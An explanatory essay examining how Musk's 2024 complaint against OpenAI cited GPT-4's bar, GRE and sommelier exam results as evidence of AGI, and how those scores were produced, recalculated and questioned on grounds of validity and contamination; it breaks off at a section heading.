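# GPT-4's exam scores as evidence of AGI in Musk's 2024 complaint against OpenAI

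## What the complaint argued and why AGI mattered

On 29 February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court, along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Musk had founded OpenAI with them in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. According to his *Complaint* (2024), he gave the nonprofit more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020, relying on a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity and keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise. AGI generally means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, but definitions differ, and the differences were important in this case.

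Musk's lawyers accused OpenAI of breaking the agreement by giving its best model, GPT-4, to Microsoft, which held 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, is a program trained on text to produce text. The lawyers based part of the accusation on the claim that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. As evidence, they cited GPT-4's reported results on the bar exam, a graduate admissions test and an exam for sommeliers.

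A complaint contains a plaintiff's allegations, which no court has yet tested. Musk's lawyers applied the phrase "upon information and belief" to the whole document, meaning that the plaintiff has grounds to think the claims true but does not vouch for them from first-hand knowledge. They repeated the phrase directly before the claim that GPT-4 is "an AGI algorithm" (paragraph 31). They did not repeat it in the sentences that give the exam scores, probably because OpenAI had published the scores itself, whereas the AGI claim was the lawyers' own inference.

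### The license and the charter definition

In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4. Musk alleged that this license covered only "pre-AGI technology" and that OpenAI's nonprofit board, rather than Microsoft, would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI (28, 69). This AGI exclusion also appears in OpenAI's own statements. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found its first public trace in July 2019, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment and its own plan to license some "pre-AGI technologies". CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* described the same arrangement, including the board's final say, from OpenAI's account of its corporate structure.

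The public documents cited OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, for the meaning of AGI. The charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard because a system would have to do most paid work better than people, and do it largely without supervision.

The exclusion mattered because Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* pointed out that this demand conflicted with the Microsoft partnership, which covered OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. Microsoft could claim an exclusive license to GPT-4 if the model was pre-AGI, and an order to give it away would conflict with that license. But if GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had "obtained no rights" to it (28), so there would be no such conflict.

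The three exhibits to Musk's complaint are OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange and the announcement of the company's launch. His lawyers did not attach the license. They relied on OpenAI's website for the terms of the exclusion, and therefore on the charter's definition of AGI. Willison notes later reporting that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had tied AGI to profits instead.

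### From exam scores to AGI

The inference runs through five steps, which the lawyers set out once in an overview and again, at more length, in the detailed allegations.

1. Microsoft's license covers only pre-AGI technology (28, 69).
2. GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for US lawyers, and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, the graduate admissions test. It scored 77% on the Advanced Sommelier exam (30, 86).
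3. GPT-4 therefore reasons better than average humans (30, 86), and its intelligence is superior to theirs on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks" (86).
4. Microsoft's own researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system (31, 87–89).
5. GPT-4 is therefore AGI and falls outside the license (31). In item B of the prayer for relief, the list of things a plaintiff wants from the court, Musk asked for a judicial determination to that effect.

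A percentile is the share of a stated group of test-takers who fell below a given score, so the first two results rank GPT-4 against other candidates. The sommelier result is only a score, and Musk's lawyers gave no human score to compare it with.

The argument's one real strength is that its evidence comes from the other side. OpenAI published the scores. The sentence in the fourth step comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, the company with the most to lose if GPT-4 turned out to be AGI. Microsoft's research site dates the paper to 22 March 2023, eight days after the model's release and long before the lawsuit.

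The argument's problems begin at its third step. The charter requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Musk's lawyers quoted nearly those words in paragraph 69. In paragraph 86, they replaced "most" with "a wide variety of" and "work" with "tasks". A few hundred tasks would be a wide variety but still a small fraction of what people do for pay. Jobs also involve more than separate tasks. Lawyers answer questions about contract law, for example, but they also have to find out which question the client needs answered. Musk's lawyers also dropped the charter's requirement that the system be "highly autonomous". An exam could provide little evidence of autonomy, since someone else sets the questions and the candidate only has to answer them.

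The looser wording seems to come from paragraph 17, where the lawyers introduce AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". Paragraph 86 combines the breadth of that definition with the charter's phrase "economically valuable". GPT-4 had a respectable claim to be AGI under paragraph 17 alone, and others defined the term similarly. An Associated Press report on the suit, carried by Fortune (2024), described AGI as general-purpose systems that match or beat humans across a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI also used a loose definition on its page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". But Musk wanted a ruling about the license, and by his own account in paragraph 69, the license excludes AGI as the charter defines it. Meeting a looser definition therefore does not take GPT-4 outside the license.

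Paragraph 18 contains a third, much higher standard. To explain why Musk regards AGI as a threat to humanity, the lawyers imagine a machine that "can solve nearly any task better than we can". Three exam results could not show that GPT-4 met that standard.

Musk's lawyers were also inconsistent about whether OpenAI had already achieved AGI. In paragraph 90 they wrote that the defendants, "having reached the threshold of AGI", then departed from their mission. In paragraph 113 they wrote that OpenAI became a closed, for-profit partner of Microsoft "shortly before achieving" the milestone for which its founders had created it. They may have meant that this change came just before GPT-4, but that reverses the order of events in paragraph 90. They also conceded that systems of GPT-4's type are still limited because they produce their output piece by piece and cannot backtrack (91). They suggested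 that Q*, a secret OpenAI project known only from press reports, might be "an even clearer and more striking example" of AGI (92), and item C of the prayer asked for a ruling on Q* as well. A plaintiff may plead in the alternative, so naming a second candidate does not legally weaken the first, but it does suggest that the lawyers did not expect GPT-4 to settle the matter.

### How much the exams carry

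The complaint mentions GPT-4's scores on the bar exam, the GRE and the sommelier exam only in paragraphs 30 and 86. Neither the breach of contract count nor the breach of fiduciary duty count mentions them. The first particular under breach of contract (125a) is that OpenAI licensed GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft, and the lawyers supported calling GPT-4 AGI with the sentence from the Microsoft researchers. The matching particular under breach of fiduciary duty (134a) repeats that sentence.

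Other parts of the case did not depend on GPT-4 being AGI. The second allegation under each of these counts concerns secrecy about GPT-4's design and the fee for using it, and the third concerns Microsoft's place on OpenAI's board. If OpenAI had promised openness for all its technology, as Musk alleged, it could have broken that promise with a model that was not AGI.

The exam scores are the only figures in the complaint that compare GPT-4 with people, so they are its only measured evidence for the claim that GPT-4 reasons better than average humans. The worked examples that the lawyers took from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (88) compare GPT-4 with an earlier, weaker version of ChatGPT, and so show progress from one model to the next.

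The sentence supports Musk's claim less than its place in the breach counts implies. An early and incomplete version of an AGI system is, on the most natural reading, not yet AGI. Under the license, a technology was either pre-AGI, and Microsoft could have rights to it, or AGI, and Microsoft could not. An incomplete AGI fits the first category at least as well as the second. In item B, Musk asked the court to find that GPT-4 "constitutes" AGI, although the researchers had avoided that verb.

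### A question for the board or for a court

The complaint also had a problem that better exam results would not have fixed. Musk's lawyers stated several times that, for purposes of the license, OpenAI's board determines whether the company has attained AGI (28, 31, 93, 112), yet they asked a judge to determine it.

Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's board had changed and could no longer be trusted to decide whether the company had reached AGI. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days he was back, and most of those directors had left. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had picked the replacements, and that the new members lacked expertise in AI and were "ill equipped by design" to judge independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI (31, 93, 110). Microsoft had also gained an observer's seat. Since Microsoft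 would lose its license to the newest models if the board found that OpenAI had reached AGI, the lawyers argued, a "captured, conflicted, and compliant" board would delay that finding indefinitely (112).

This account of incentives is plausible even if every new director was honest, but it gives less support to the claim about GPT-4. The old board, whose expertise and independence Musk's lawyers praised (97, 112), was in office for eight months after GPT-4's release, and the lawyers did not allege that it ever found the model to be AGI. They did allege that a breakthrough in AGI led to Altman's dismissal, but they tied it to Q* (98). They cited no rule of contract law that lets a court take over a decision the contract gives to someone else, and they did not ask for the more modest remedy of having disinterested directors decide. They also did not name Microsoft as a defendant, though item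 B concerned the extent of Microsoft's rights.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler remarked at the time that a trial would in effect ask a jury to settle the definition of AGI, and that the jurors would probably know very little about the technology. That did not quite happen at the trial of Musk's later federal suit, where, according to The Information, AGI was ever-present but not discussed directly.

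### The first replies

OpenAI first responded a day after the filing, in a memo to staff from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, which Axios' *Memos* (2024) quoted at length. Kwon denied that GPT-4 was AGI. He argued that it could solve small tasks in many jobs, but that the ratio of work done by humans to work done by GPT-4 "remains staggeringly high". He also argued that an AGI would be a highly autonomous system able to "devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges", and that GPT-4 could not do this. Altman sent his own message in support.

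Kwon's first reason restores what paragraph 86 had left out. It uses all paid work as the measure, as the charter does, and distinguishes small tasks from jobs. However, it is weak evidence about ability, because the charter's test is whether a system outperforms people, while Kwon's ratio measures how much work people had so far given it. A new and very capable system would do little of the world's work in its first year because firms are slow to reorganise. His second reason sets a stricter test than the charter does. Most economically valuable work doesn't require novel solutions to longstanding challenges, and most people who do it well have never produced one. Musk's lawyers had made the definition easier to meet, and Kwon made it harder, which in both cases suited their own side.

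OpenAI was blunter in court, where its lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a filing that Fortune (2024) reported on 12 March. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that the claims would probably fail, but that winning might not be the point for Musk, who was getting his story on the record.

Musk's own public remarks fitted Kwon's standard better than they fitted his complaint. In November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, Musk discussed AGI in an on-stage interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, as the Western Standard reported. In the transcript from Rev (2023), he described a system that could match J.K. Rowling as a novelist, discover new physics or invent new technology, and said it was "less than three years" away. In April 2024, with the suit under way, he predicted that AGI, if defined as "smarter than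 the smartest human", would probably arrive the next year or within two years (BusinessLIVE, 2024). Neither remark strictly contradicts the complaint, because both set a higher bar than the charter does. A system could outperform most people at most paid work without discovering any physics. Still, if Musk believed that AGI had arrived in March 2023, he might have been expected to say so on one of these occasions.

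Few specialists disputed GPT-4's breadth. When it was released, Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that it could diagnose patients, write software, play chess and write articles. In a critique from the same period, which Communications of the ACM republished, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that GPT-4 did astonishingly well on standardized tests, including the GRE. But he argued that it had solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability, and that nobody could yet rely on it to guide robots or scientific discovery. Marcus had thus accepted the second step of Musk's argument, but rejected its conclusion, a year before Musk's lawyers made it.

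Some experts would have set the bar lower. An essay that mentions Musk's suit, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, notes that current and former Google executives had already declared AGI to be here. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed grading systems by level instead of classifying them as AGI or not. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists the levels, from lowest to highest, as "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman", so a fairly weak general system can count as AGI of the lowest grade. Altman also said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. That may well be the more sensible view, but it is hard to apply to a license under which Microsoft's rights would end on the day OpenAI attained AGI.

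## How GPT-4's exam scores were produced and recalculated

All three exam results in Musk's complaint appear in a table of 34 results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI published when it released the model. OpenAI's staff ran most of the exams, but outside collaborators ran the bar exam. The bar exam result, a score in the 90th percentile, became the best known, and OpenAI documented it the least.

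### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI's staff tested GPT-4 on the most recent official past papers they could find, or on practice exams from study guides they bought. They did not train it specifically for these exams, and they checked whether the questions appeared in its training data.

For multiple-choice tests, OpenAI's staff began each prompt with several questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the right answer. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose a letter. For most exams, the staff had two test papers. They adjusted their method on one, then ran GPT-4 on the other once for the final score.

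GPT-4 answered each written question only once, because expert grading was slow. For formal essays, the prompt contained a high-scoring sample essay from the GRE. One or two contractors experienced in grading such essays marked GPT-4's. OpenAI graded other written answers on technical content, using the official public rubrics.

The staff then converted the marks to each exam's scale. On the GRE, for example, they multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130, so GPT-4's verbal score of 169 means it got 97.5% right. Finally, they looked up the percentile in published distributions of human scores. They named their sources for most of these distributions, but not for the bar exam's.

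The 99th percentile in the complaint corresponds to that 169, and the 90th to a score of 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. The 77% on the Advanced Sommelier exam is the share of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 answered correctly, not a percentile. OpenAI labelled the test "theory knowledge", and it involved no tasting. GPT-4 scored 92% and 86% on the two easier sommelier exams. OpenAI published no human scores for any of these sommelier exams, so the 77% doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with human candidates.

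### The results that the complaint leaves out

The same table contains much weaker results:

| Exam | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative | 163 / 170 | about 80th | about 25th |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP English Language | 2 / 5 | 14th–44th | 14th–44th |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
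| AMC 10 (mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 392 | below 5th | below 5th |

Advanced Placement (AP) exams are for high-school students taking college-level courses. Their percentiles are ranges because many candidates share each of the five grades.

Musk's lawyers cited only the best of GPT-4's scores on the GRE's three parts. On the writing part, GPT-4 scored close to the median candidate. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on that part or on the AP English exams. Its 30 points on the AMC 10 are about what random guessing would earn, since each question has five options.

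Some of these results are less damaging to the AGI claim than they look. People who enter programming contests are far better at programming than the average human, so a low rank among them doesn't show that GPT-4 programs worse than the average human. The Codeforces rating also averages very uneven results. GPT-4 solved nothing in roughly half of the simulated runs, which gave it a rating of zero, but it rated about 1300 in its best single contest. The AP English results are harder to explain away, because those candidates are teenagers and the exams test reading and writing English prose, which is close to what GPT-4 was built for.

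GPT-4 beat the typical candidate on most of the exams in the table. But a claim of general superiority would also have to hold for essays and contest mathematics, and OpenAI's own figures show that it does not.

### The bar exam study

The bar exam score comes from a separate study, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), in which the researchers gave GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. A draft had been public since 2023. Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito are legal scholars. Their co-authors, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo, worked for the legal software company Casetext, which had just launched an assistant powered by GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). Both Gao and Arredondo therefore had a commercial interest in a good result.

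Half of the exam's 400 points come from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. Six essay questions are worth another 120 points, and two performance tests, in which candidates draft legal documents from a supplied file, are worth the remaining 80.

For the MBE, the team used an official full-length practice exam and averaged GPT-4's results over repeated runs. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the average student and 49.2% for ChatGPT, which then ran on a version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 beat the student average in five of seven subjects and scored below it in constitutional law and torts.

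The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Human candidates get all parts of a question at once, but the team gave them to GPT-4 one at a time because it had found that this produced more detailed answers. Two team members, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, then agreed on grades by comparing GPT-4's answers with sample answers published by state bars. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 and 2.8. GPT-4's worst mistakes included miscalculating the distribution of assets from an invalid trust and muddling the Rule Against Perpetuities, which many law students also get wrong.

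Katz and colleagues added up GPT-4's 157 points on the MBE, 84 on the essays and 56 on the performance tests to get 297. OpenAI reported 298, and the difference is probably due to rounding. ChatGPT's total was 213, the same as GPT-3.5's in OpenAI's table.

The written points were awarded in proportion to the grades. A grade of 4.2 is 70% of the maximum of 6, so the two written parts received 70% of their available points, 84 and 56. In a real sitting, examiners rescale the written marks so that their average and spread match those of the MBE. The 140 points for writing are therefore a rougher estimate than the MBE score, even if every grade was fair.

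### One score, four percentiles

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) investigated the source of GPT-4's 90th-percentile score. He had released a preprint in 2023, so the figure was already in dispute when Musk's lawyers used it. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for it. Martínez found that none of the sources OpenAI cited for its other percentiles covered the bar exam. The early draft by Katz's team mentioned the figure only in a footnote, which cited a chart "generally available online".

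The most likely source is Illinois, which published percentile charts for its own bar exam, a similar test, until it switched to the Uniform Bar Exam in 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. On the July 2018 chart, the same score is at the 70th percentile, and GPT-4's score is at about the 68th.

The two charts differ because different people take the exam in February and July. Many who fail in July try again in February, and they tend to score lower than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. In February 2023, 62% of the state's first-time candidates passed, compared with 35% of repeaters. ABA Journal's *Repeat test-takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) reports that 71% of candidates nationwide were repeaters in February 2026.

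July candidates include repeaters too, about 23% of them nationally, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates alone. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their average on the MBE is 143.8, and because the written half is scaled to match, he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He then worked out the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, from the formula

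σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the average and z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the share of failing candidates lies. Using New York's pass mark and pass rate, he got a spread that, judging from his table of percentiles, is about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

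To compare GPT-4 with people who had passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. This left 69% of first-time candidates. GPT-4 outscored 62% of the original group, including the 31% who failed, so it outscored 31 of every 69 who passed, or about 45%. Martínez's abstract gives this figure as about the 48th percentile, but his results tables list GPT-4 at the 45th and a score of 300 at the 48th.

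| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because Martínez combined a national average with one state's pass rate and scores only roughly follow a bell curve. The 15th percentile for writing is probably somewhat too low, because he also removed everyone with a written score below 135, and some candidates with such scores pass by doing well on the MBE. He acknowledged that it was implausible to assume they all failed, but he expected the errors in the two halves of the exam to cancel out. That would not correct the written figure on its own. These errors also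 don't make the 90th percentile more accurate, since it depends on comparing GPT-4 with a group made up mostly of people who had already failed.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time candidates are a fair test of whether GPT-4 did better than the average candidate, and its 62nd percentile rank among them supports that claim. For the claim that GPT-4 outperforms lawyers, the closest group in the table is the candidates who passed, and GPT-4 ranks slightly below their median. The improvement over GPT-3.5 is large either way, since Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

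### Checking the score itself

Martínez also checked GPT-4's score of 298 by repeating the multiple-choice part 50 times, with the two prompts that Katz's team had used and five settings for the randomness of the output. GPT-4 got 75.6% right on average, almost exactly the original result. Changing the randomness made no significant difference, but a bigger change to the prompt did. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when the prompt only asked GPT-4 to answer the question, and rose to 79.5% when the prompt included solved examples. Those results correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

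He had more serious doubts about the written half. Official graders train for the job and mark each question from a detailed guide. Before they start, they all mark the same 30 essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they agree. The two authors who graded GPT-4 reported no rubric and no such training, and at first they did not grade blind. They relied on sample answers from Maryland, whose examiners describe the answers as successful but not necessarily perfect. Nobody outside the Maryland board knows what scores those answers received, so it is hard to say what score an answer of similar quality deserves.

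Martínez calculated that if GPT-4's true written score was nine points lower, it would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates on the written half of the exam. He also found it odd that GPT-4 did so well on the bar exam's essays after doing badly on AP English. But the 42nd percentile, which comes from his own recalculation, is roughly in line with GPT-4's other writing results, so the bar exam result is much less odd than it first appeared.

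Katz and colleagues conceded in the journal version that they could not reproduce the official grading. They argued that the sample answers, their own debates over each score and a deliberately conservative standard made a decisive error unlikely. Other lawyers had also given selected answers scores at least as high. The team posted all of GPT-4's answers online and invited readers to judge them. These points are a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 passed, but they do not address its percentile.

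GPT-4's reported score was a pass in every jurisdiction that used the exam, where pass marks ranged from 260 to 273. To fail in Arizona, which had the highest pass mark, it would have had to score 25 points lower on the written half, with an average grade below 3.5 instead of 4.2. Martínez agreed that the grading would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the result. Even with the bare prompt, GPT-4's total would have been about 290. But a pass is a much weaker result than the 90th percentile, because on Martínez's figures more than two-thirds of first-time candidates reach 270.

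### Later bar exam results

Newer models do much better than GPT-4 on the multiple-choice part. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 MBE questions correctly, though these may not have been the questions GPT-4 faced. Descrybe was promoting its own legal product, so it had little reason to overstate its competitors' scores.

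Tests of written answers are harder to run. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) left out the essays and performance tests because the researchers could not afford enough expert graders. Studies of other countries' exams provide some of the missing evidence, but their results are mixed. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on India's objective law exams. On written papers from another Indian exam, however, most graders gave the human answers higher marks in two subjects, and the human and AI answers did about equally well in a third, ethics.

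In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the admission threshold for Taiwan's bar exam. Two other AI models did the grading, and the Chinese essay was left out. The best model came close to the average admitted candidate's score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers three essay questions from the Thai bar exam, with a usual pass mark of 15 out of 30. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and five other recent models scored between 8 and 12. By those scores, three of the eight models passed, although the paper counts two. Of the 42 students who took the same test, 15 passed.

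The gap between models is also wide in *GPBam* (2026), a test of writing full legal opinions on German public law, graded by AI models. Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67, and the next best openly available model scored 44.

In the United States, the NCBE is replacing the Uniform Bar Exam, which will end in February 2028, with a version that puts more weight on lawyering skills and less on memorization. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing scores across the two because the new exam uses a scale of 500 to 750. GPT-4's 298 on the old exam therefore has no equivalent on the new one.

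## What a human exam measures when a machine takes it

Examiners can test only a small part of what they want to know about a candidate. Bar examiners want to know whether a law graduate is fit to practise, but they cannot watch every graduate at work, so they set two days of questions and infer the rest from the answers. Psychologists call the underlying quality, in this case legal competence, a "construct". A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct people take it to measure.

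The inference works for law graduates because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can apply the hearsay rule to an unfamiliar set of facts can almost always follow a conversation, remember last week's meeting and ask for help with a case that is too hard, so the bar exam doesn't need questions about these abilities. Most candidates have also spent three years at law school, and a pass only adds to the great deal employers already know about any graduate.

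They knew much less about GPT-4. Its pass showed that it could answer bar exam questions, but not whether it had the abilities that usually accompany a pass. It fell short in at least two respects, since OpenAI reported that it did not learn from experience and sometimes made up facts. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that bar exam results for AI encourage misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. They don't show that any exam result influenced the lawyers. But the example illustrates the gap between passing the exam and having those abilities, since people who know enough law to pass the bar rarely invent precedents by accident.

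### The argument from validity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023) that memorization is a matter of degree. Even if GPT-4 had never seen a particular exam question, it had seen many similar ones, so it could answer with much shallower reasoning than a student needs. They also argued that the bar exam overemphasizes subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and underemphasizes practical skills. They wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their jobs instead of comparing people and models on exams.

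Sühr and colleagues make a more formal argument from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement. In a simple model, a candidate's score on each question depends partly on a trait that nobody can observe directly:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the score on question i, ξ is the candidate's level of the trait, and ε_i is random error. α_i is the question's baseline, and λ_i, the factor loading, is how strongly the score depends on the trait. Test designers estimate α_i and λ_i from the answers of many people.

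Before applying the test to a new group, they need to check for measurement invariance. This means that members of the group who have a certain level of the trait get the same distribution of scores as anyone else at that level:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores, y is the level of the trait and g is the group. A contract law question might fail this condition for a language model. A student may have to reason from principles to answer it, whereas a model trained on thousands of solved contract questions may need less reasoning. The loading would then be lower for models, and a high score would be weaker evidence of reasoning.

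OpenAI did not test for invariance, and it couldn't have done so with GPT-4 alone, because loadings describe how scores vary across many test-takers. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what a representative sample of models would be. Some evidence from other tests suggests that invariance is unlikely. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. However, those tests concern attitudes, so a model can give the answers people approve of, which it can't do to pass a law exam.

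The psychometric argument is strongest against the claim that GPT-4 reasons better than average humans, because reasoning is a trait. It is weaker against claims about what GPT-4 can do. If models' bar scores predicted how well they drafted contracts, the scores would be useful evidence about paid work, whether or not models and people shared a trait. Musk's lawyers gave no evidence that the scores predict performance at such work.

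### Contamination

Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection was contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. Their evidence came from Codeforces programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He had pointed out that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September, but none from after 12 September. When given a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

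The samples are small, but memorization is by far the most likely explanation, because a programmer who had learned to solve easy problems would not lose the skill within a week. Memorization did not inflate the Codeforces rating in OpenAI's report, because OpenAI used recent contests. For most other exams, Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date, so nobody could repeat the experiment.

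OpenAI ran its own check. Its staff removed spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three random strings of 50 characters and searched the training data for them. If they found any of the three, they counted the question as contaminated and calculated GPT-4's score without it. The results for the exams in Musk's complaint were:

| Exam | Contaminated questions | Score on all questions | Score without them |
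|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 / 400 | 298 / 400 |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | 169 / 170 | 169 / 170 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 4% | 77% | 77% |

Contamination, meaning that exam questions appeared in the training data, did not reliably help GPT-4. On the GRE, it answered all ten contaminated questions correctly and 29 of the other 30. On the LSAT, the law school admission test, it got 64% of the contaminated questions right and 84% of the rest. Its GRE essays were average even though both writing prompts were in its training data.

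The check would miss a question with the names and numbers changed, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor called it "brittle". OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. It also did not explicitly check the much smaller dataset of human feedback that it used later in training. For the bar exam, OpenAI lists 400 questions, but 400 is the number of points on the exam, so it is unclear what the 0% refers to.

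Narayanan and Kapoor were about half right to infer that OpenAI's collaborators had given GPT-4 a fresh bar exam. The multiple-choice questions came from a practice exam, but the written ones dated from July 2022, after GPT-4's training data ended. Having seen the questions in training therefore can't explain the whole bar result. The more serious worry is that GPT-4 had learned from so many similar questions.

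### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers can investigate that worry by changing a familiar task so that memorized answers no longer work. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had fooled ChatGPT by changing some details of a business school question. But a reader who tried her prompt on GPT-4 reported that it answered correctly every time.

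Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran a much larger experiment with 11 tasks. They kept the reasoning procedure of each task the same but changed one of its usual conditions. In base 9, for example, there is no digit 9, so 27 + 62 equals 100 instead of 89. They also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood each change, such as which number comes next in base 9. These are some of the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, when they asked it to think step by step:

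| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Understanding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a Python program's output | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logical deduction | Premises that violate common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
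| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 usually interpreted the change correctly but often failed to apply it. On the chess task, it scored barely above the 50% that guessing would earn. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in the rarer bases 9 and 11. That pattern suggests that its performance depended partly on similar problems in its training data.

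GPT-4 beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and 16 worked examples raised its base 9 accuracy to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues described reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, and did not conclude that GPT-4 only recites. They acknowledged that some altered tasks may be harder than the originals. They did not test people, who would probably also make more mistakes in base 9, at least under time pressure.

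Deduction is the closest of these tasks to a law exam, and GPT-4's accuracy on it fell by only 16 points. That is fairly good evidence of some real reasoning ability. But we still can't interpret GPT-4's exam scores as we would a student's, because its ability depended so much on how familiar the task was.

Applying these figures to current models would be a mistake. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that language models have in some cases solved open problems in mathematics, and no model could have memorized those answers. But some unusual sensitivity to wording remains. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schröder and others in which people and language models responded differently to subtle changes in the meaning of test items.

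### Novel prompts in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*

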